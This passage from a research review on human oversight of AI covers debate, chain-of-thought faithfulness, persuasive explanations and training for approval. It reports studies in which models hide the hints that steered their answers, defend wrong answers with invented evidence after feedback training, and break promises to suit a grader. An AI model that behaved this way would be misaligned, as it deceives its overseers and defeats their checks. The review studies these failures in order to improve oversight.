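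Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe mixed early results on debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate did help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly. Some of the benefit that Michael, Khan and their colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages that the judge had not seen.

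Two recent experiments recorded people's own answers before the debate.

| Experiment | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology claims (2026) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology claims (2026) | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The first is from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which 68 people judged whether factual claims were true. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. Both formats had three rounds and allowed the judges to question the AI.

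The single adviser was highly persuasive. In the 140 sessions where it argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time (an RSR of 0.49). When the judge was wrong and the adviser argued for the right answer, the judge switched 75% of the time. People with mainstream views abandoned a right answer less often in debates (8.6%) than in sessions with a single adviser (22.9%). Among sceptics, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the formats.

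This supports the idea that one-sided reasons misled people in the loan experiment. In a debate, one debater also argues for the user's first answer, so a user who was right at the start hears reasons to keep that answer.

The second experiment, by Carro and colleagues, gives weaker support than its 16-point gain suggests. After a debate, 53 of 92 answers were right, which is not clearly better than chance. People had started below 50%, partly because the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers with true and false beliefs about each topic. Accuracy after a debate was also not clearly higher than after a single adviser.

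Combining several people's answers improved accuracy more. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion produced no gain beyond that from the debate. An organisation with several overseers may therefore do better to collect their judgements separately.

Neither experiment shows that asking questions helped. Everyone in the COVID-19 study could ask them, so there was no comparison group, but questioning a single adviser did not make people more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people saw completed debates that they could not interrupt, and their accuracy still improved. In preliminary tests with an AI judge, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect, and they note that Khan and colleagues had reached a similar result. The benefit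 of debate seems to come from hearing both sides.

These experiments also made the judge's job easier than an overseer's would be, because one of the two answers was always right and one debater always defended it. Two models debating a flawed report could argue about its conclusion without either mentioning the faulty data behind it.

### Clinicians who work with a better system

Medicine does not always meet the five conditions either. Clinicians increasingly work with systems that match or outperform them, as the ear doctors and the physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did. Much like the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind, a doctor in that position has an answer, but it is often worse than the software's.

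This weakens the argument that clinical evidence is irrelevant to frontier models. But doctors can order a test to check the software's answer, even if the software is better than they are at reading scans. A biopsy, for example, shows whether a mass on a mammogram is cancer. Engineers can similarly test code when they can run it. Someone grading a report on an unfamiliar subject may have no equivalent test, particularly if the report's main claim is a forecast or a new scientific idea.

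### Methods that carry over

Overseers who could not have written a report can still record a view before reading it. They can list the questions it has to answer, a plausible range for its main figure and any result that would surprise them. In the data-analysis study, users who had first asked where the data recorded the outcome they wanted to predict would have had reason to distrust the 90% accuracy. Engineers can write tests before they see the code. But the evidence for recording a view first comes from tasks that people could do themselves, such as choosing a teaching plan. Every judge in the two recent debate experiments recorded an answer first, so neither experiment can show whether this helped.

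Overseers can also break a task into parts they can judge. Jain and colleagues had people check one sentence at a time, and Epoch graded each requirement separately. An AI grader could check some of the parts. RAND found that a single rubric improved AI graders' accuracy more than complicated procedures did, and in several cases made them at least as accurate as non-expert people. But checking the parts cannot reveal every error in the whole. Every step of an analysis with data leakage can run correctly, and an agent can do damage through a series of commands that each look harmless. So someone also has to check how the parts fit together and whether anything is missing.

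The third method is to plant known errors and count how many of them overseers catch. Because the organisation knows that these outputs are wrong, it can tell whether overseers judged them correctly. Planting errors may also make overseers more careful, as the trainees in the process-control experiment became after seeing their aid fail. Overseers who know that some errors are planted have more reason to check an AI that seldom makes mistakes of its own.

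An organisation has to plant a fair number of errors to measure how well its overseers catch them. If a team catches 25 out of 50, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Planting one error per person, as in Anthropic's study, can measure the catch rate of a large group but reveals almost nothing about any individual. The errors also have to resemble the ones the model makes. A clearly dangerous command tests whether people are reading, while an analysis with data leakage also tests whether they understand what they read. The organisation can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so a good score does not show that its overseers would catch a new kind.

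## When the model under oversight writes the explanation

When an overseer asks a language model why it gave an answer, the explanation comes from the system they are checking, whereas a heatmap comes from a separate method that analyses the classifier. The model's reply may leave out what drove the answer, it may persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and training may have favoured replies that win approval. Overseers can learn more by rerunning the model on an altered request or by using evidence the model did not supply, although these checks also have weaknesses.

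### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people, and from utility, which is whether it helps them reach their goal. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible.

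Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often test whether this reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to the question. For example, a model might answer B to a multiple-choice question, then switch to C when the question includes a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The note probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention the note.

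Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models in *Lie to Me*. The models switched to the wrong answer suggested by the hint in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
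| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Models least often acknowledged two hints that resemble ordinary conversation, where users give their own opinion or remind the model of what it said before. A model that repeats an overseer's first judgement, as GPT-4 seems to have done with the physicians' diagnoses, may therefore give no sign that the judgement influenced its answer.

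Overseers may also see only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some of the gap may arise because multiple-choice questions don't call for long answers, but overseers who see only an answer that omits the hint still don't learn about it.

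These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for the model DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, whereas a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found 39%. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying Young's own cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also cites Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The results show that models often omit an influence, but no single rate applies to models in general.

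A model's written reasoning reveals more when the model needs it to reach the answer. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, hints towards a wrong answer. Some hints stated the answer outright, while others encoded it in a calculation. All the models followed the plain hints to some extent, often without saying so. GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it gave that answer with no hint. When following the hint took a calculation, this rate fell close to the no-hint level for most models, because they generally had to write the calculation down. Some may have failed to decode the harder hints. Even so, the result suggests that an overseer can learn more from written reasoning when the answer depends on a long analysis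 than when it depends on a simple influence, such as a user's stated opinion.

A model's reasoning can also look responsible while describing a different task from the one the user set. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models handled sources they were supposed to represent faithfully. In one set of cases, 65.1% of a Claude model's reasoning argued that the source was misinformation, and the model then gave an unfaithful account of it. A reader who hadn't seen the original instruction could mistake this reasoning for careful work.

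### Predicting what the model will do next

Explanations can omit influences and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. For example, a model might decide that a patient has heart disease and explain why, and the observer then predicts its decision about a patient who differs in one or two details. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

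Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers predict 80% of a model's answers correctly without its explanation and 84% with it, the explanation removes 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 20%. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The observers were other AI models, so people might gain more or less.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving it into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

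Models are less reliable when a user asks what would have changed their answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have made the risk low, and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would have. The researchers tested such replies by giving seven models the altered case in a new conversation.

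When the models could propose any change, the changes they proposed almost always reversed their predictions but were often too large to be informative. Asked what would raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest possible house with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually proposed one that was too small. In a task about predicting income, the share of proposed changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

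The chat interface in the loan experiment answered the same kind of question by searching for a change that reversed the prediction. A language model that writes its own answer may not have run such a search, though the two replies could look identical to a user. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can vary between identical runs, so one reply may not be representative.

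### Persuasion without better evidence

An explanation from a language model may also be more convincing than its evidence justifies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss UK policies by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied their earlier conversations, the AI still moved people 4.1 points further.

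The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made its messages as short and slow as the debaters'. This cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the study's groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with people's sense that the other party had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

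The AI in this study had instructions to persuade, and the policies had no right answers to check, so the study shows that a model can change people's opinions but does not measure how far explanations mislead overseers. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that would not help an overseer who approves an output within minutes. The result gives organisations a reason to test shorter explanations, although the researchers changed length and speed together and cannot say which mattered more.

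In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to oversight. Their 320 participants judged whether students would pass a course or whether people earned above a certain income, with predictions from GPT-4o that were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a written explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

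Participants followed the AI's predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The increase was only marginally significant with mildly persuasive explanations, and reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. The researchers got the neutral explanations by simply asking GPT-4o to explain its prediction. Telling a model to avoid persuasive language would therefore not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

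An exploratory analysis found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The explanations did not make participants more accurate, even though participants learned the right answer after every case, a condition that Berger and colleagues had linked to better results from explanations. Participants could not ask GPT-4o anything, so the experiment does not show whether a conversation would have improved or worsened the results.

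### Training for approval

Developers often train language models on human feedback. People rate outputs, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If raters sometimes approve convincing mistakes, this process rewards those mistakes as well as right answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this effect in two small models that are now well out of date. One answered questions about long passages and defended its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they accepted.

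| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' actual accuracy. Afterwards, the first model defended wrong answers more consistently, using invented evidence that evaluators found more credible or passages selected to support them. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as before, or slightly more, so they were not putting in less effort. Models rewarded for correctness itself misled people far less often.

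Since then, developers have greatly expanded training on tasks that a program can grade. This removes some human misjudgements from the reward, but a model can still learn to aim at whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training.

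They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
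|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. In related tests, the models discussed the grader in their reasoning in 30–32% of cases and acted to suit it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of cases, they acted to suit the grader without mentioning it.

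OpenAI did not release these versions, and the experiment measured actions, not explanations. That such a model would also shape its explanations to please an overseer is an inference, but a reasonable one where the overseer's approval counts as success. Dhoot and colleagues found a related change in OLMo-3, a model whose developers published versions from several training stages. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the right answer, recognised that the hint disagreed, and openly followed the hint anyway. After further training on which of two answers was preferable, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. This evidence comes from one family of models, and other training methods may have different effects.

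### What a plausible follow-up answer is worth

Questioning a model can expose an error if its answers about wrong outputs tend to be worse than its answers about right ones. A classifier does not adjust its heatmap to suit the radiologist, so if it has learned the wrong pattern, the heatmap may highlight areas that should raise doubts, as happened with the biased model tested by Jabbour and colleagues. A language model, by contrast, writes a new answer to each question. If its training rewarded answers that people find satisfactory, it may give a satisfactory answer even when its original output was wrong.

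To illustrate the effect on an overseer, suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and, when it is right, answers 90% of follow-up questions plausibly. The overseer asks three questions and receives three plausible answers. For simplicity, the quality of each answer is independent of the others.

| Chance of a plausible answer when the model is wrong | Chance that the output is wrong after three plausible answers |
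|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 15% |
| 90% | 20% |

Questioning is a good test in the first row, so the overseer has reason to feel reassured. In the last row, it gives no information, and the overseer should be as doubtful as at the start. Overseers would probably still feel more confident, and they cannot tell from the conversation alone which row applies. An organisation could estimate this by having staff question a model about outputs already known to be right or wrong.

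### Checking without taking the model's word

Overseers can check a model's answers against outside evidence instead of trusting them. This is the best available defence, but the evaluators studied by Wen and colleagues could do this and still accepted more errors. Some may have run out of time, since they had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The programmers who evaluated code tended to write a few simple tests, and training had rewarded the model's programs for passing simple tests. The researchers' full sets, which averaged 34 tests per problem, still exposed the errors. A check is therefore more informative if training has not already rewarded the model for passing similar checks.

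Overseers can also check a stated reason by changing the input and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this method in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma-3-27B's description of a function named randomNum(max, min) stated that randomNum(10, 2) would return numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". This test showed that the names had caused the error, without relying on the model's own explanation.

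A full investigation of this kind, with 5 to 15 such changes, cost about $1 to $2, which is cheap for an important decision but not for every output. Like smoothing a mass's edge in a mammogram, it cannot show whether the output is right.

### Asking a second model

A second model did not write the original answer, so it has no earlier statement to justify. It may also be able to predict the first model's behaviour as well as the first model can. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. Both results could be true, because the first concerns yes-or-no predictions after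 special training and the second concerns ordinary explanations from larger models.

The greater danger is that the two models make the same mistakes, a risk that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) states in its title. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, each gets ten wrong, and whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong answer.

| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
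|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Only one wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, agreement between two models reduces the chance of a mistake from 10% to about 1% if their errors are unrelated, but only to 6.5% if they share most of their errors. The pair with shared errors would still seem to work better, because it produces fewer disagreements for people to resolve. An organisation should therefore measure how many errors two models share on questions with known answers, rather than judge the pair by how often it agrees.

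The second model should also answer before it sees the first one's explanation, because an explanation can mislead even a capable reviewer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker AI readers predict that behaviour but misled stronger ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

### Reading the model's internal states

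Interpretability tools analyse a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, instead of relying on the model's own account. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools. One answers questions about the activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third breaks them into labelled features. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted, with or without one of the tools, whether a specific change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

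None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that the first caused the second. The second tool gave the cause explicitly for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. In the example of the misread function, such a tool might report that the model was representing both "maximum" and the wrong range, leaving the overseer to guess the connection.

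Tools of the same kind had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that a detector that reads activations was almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model trained to sabotage its code, but did little better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary feedback training. An implanted quirk may leave an unusual trace that ordinary mistakes do not. Developers should therefore test such a tool on mistakes the model makes by itself before using it for oversight.

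The 2026 result does not rule out interpretability as a check, because the main tests used two fairly small models and the researchers excluded tools that test a model by altering its activations. But overseers who can edit the prompt and rerun the model do not need interpretability tools to test a suspected cause. Developers most want these tools for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. There is no independent way to check the answer in such cases, so the tools' failure on causes that researchers could verify is a reason to give their readings little weight for now.
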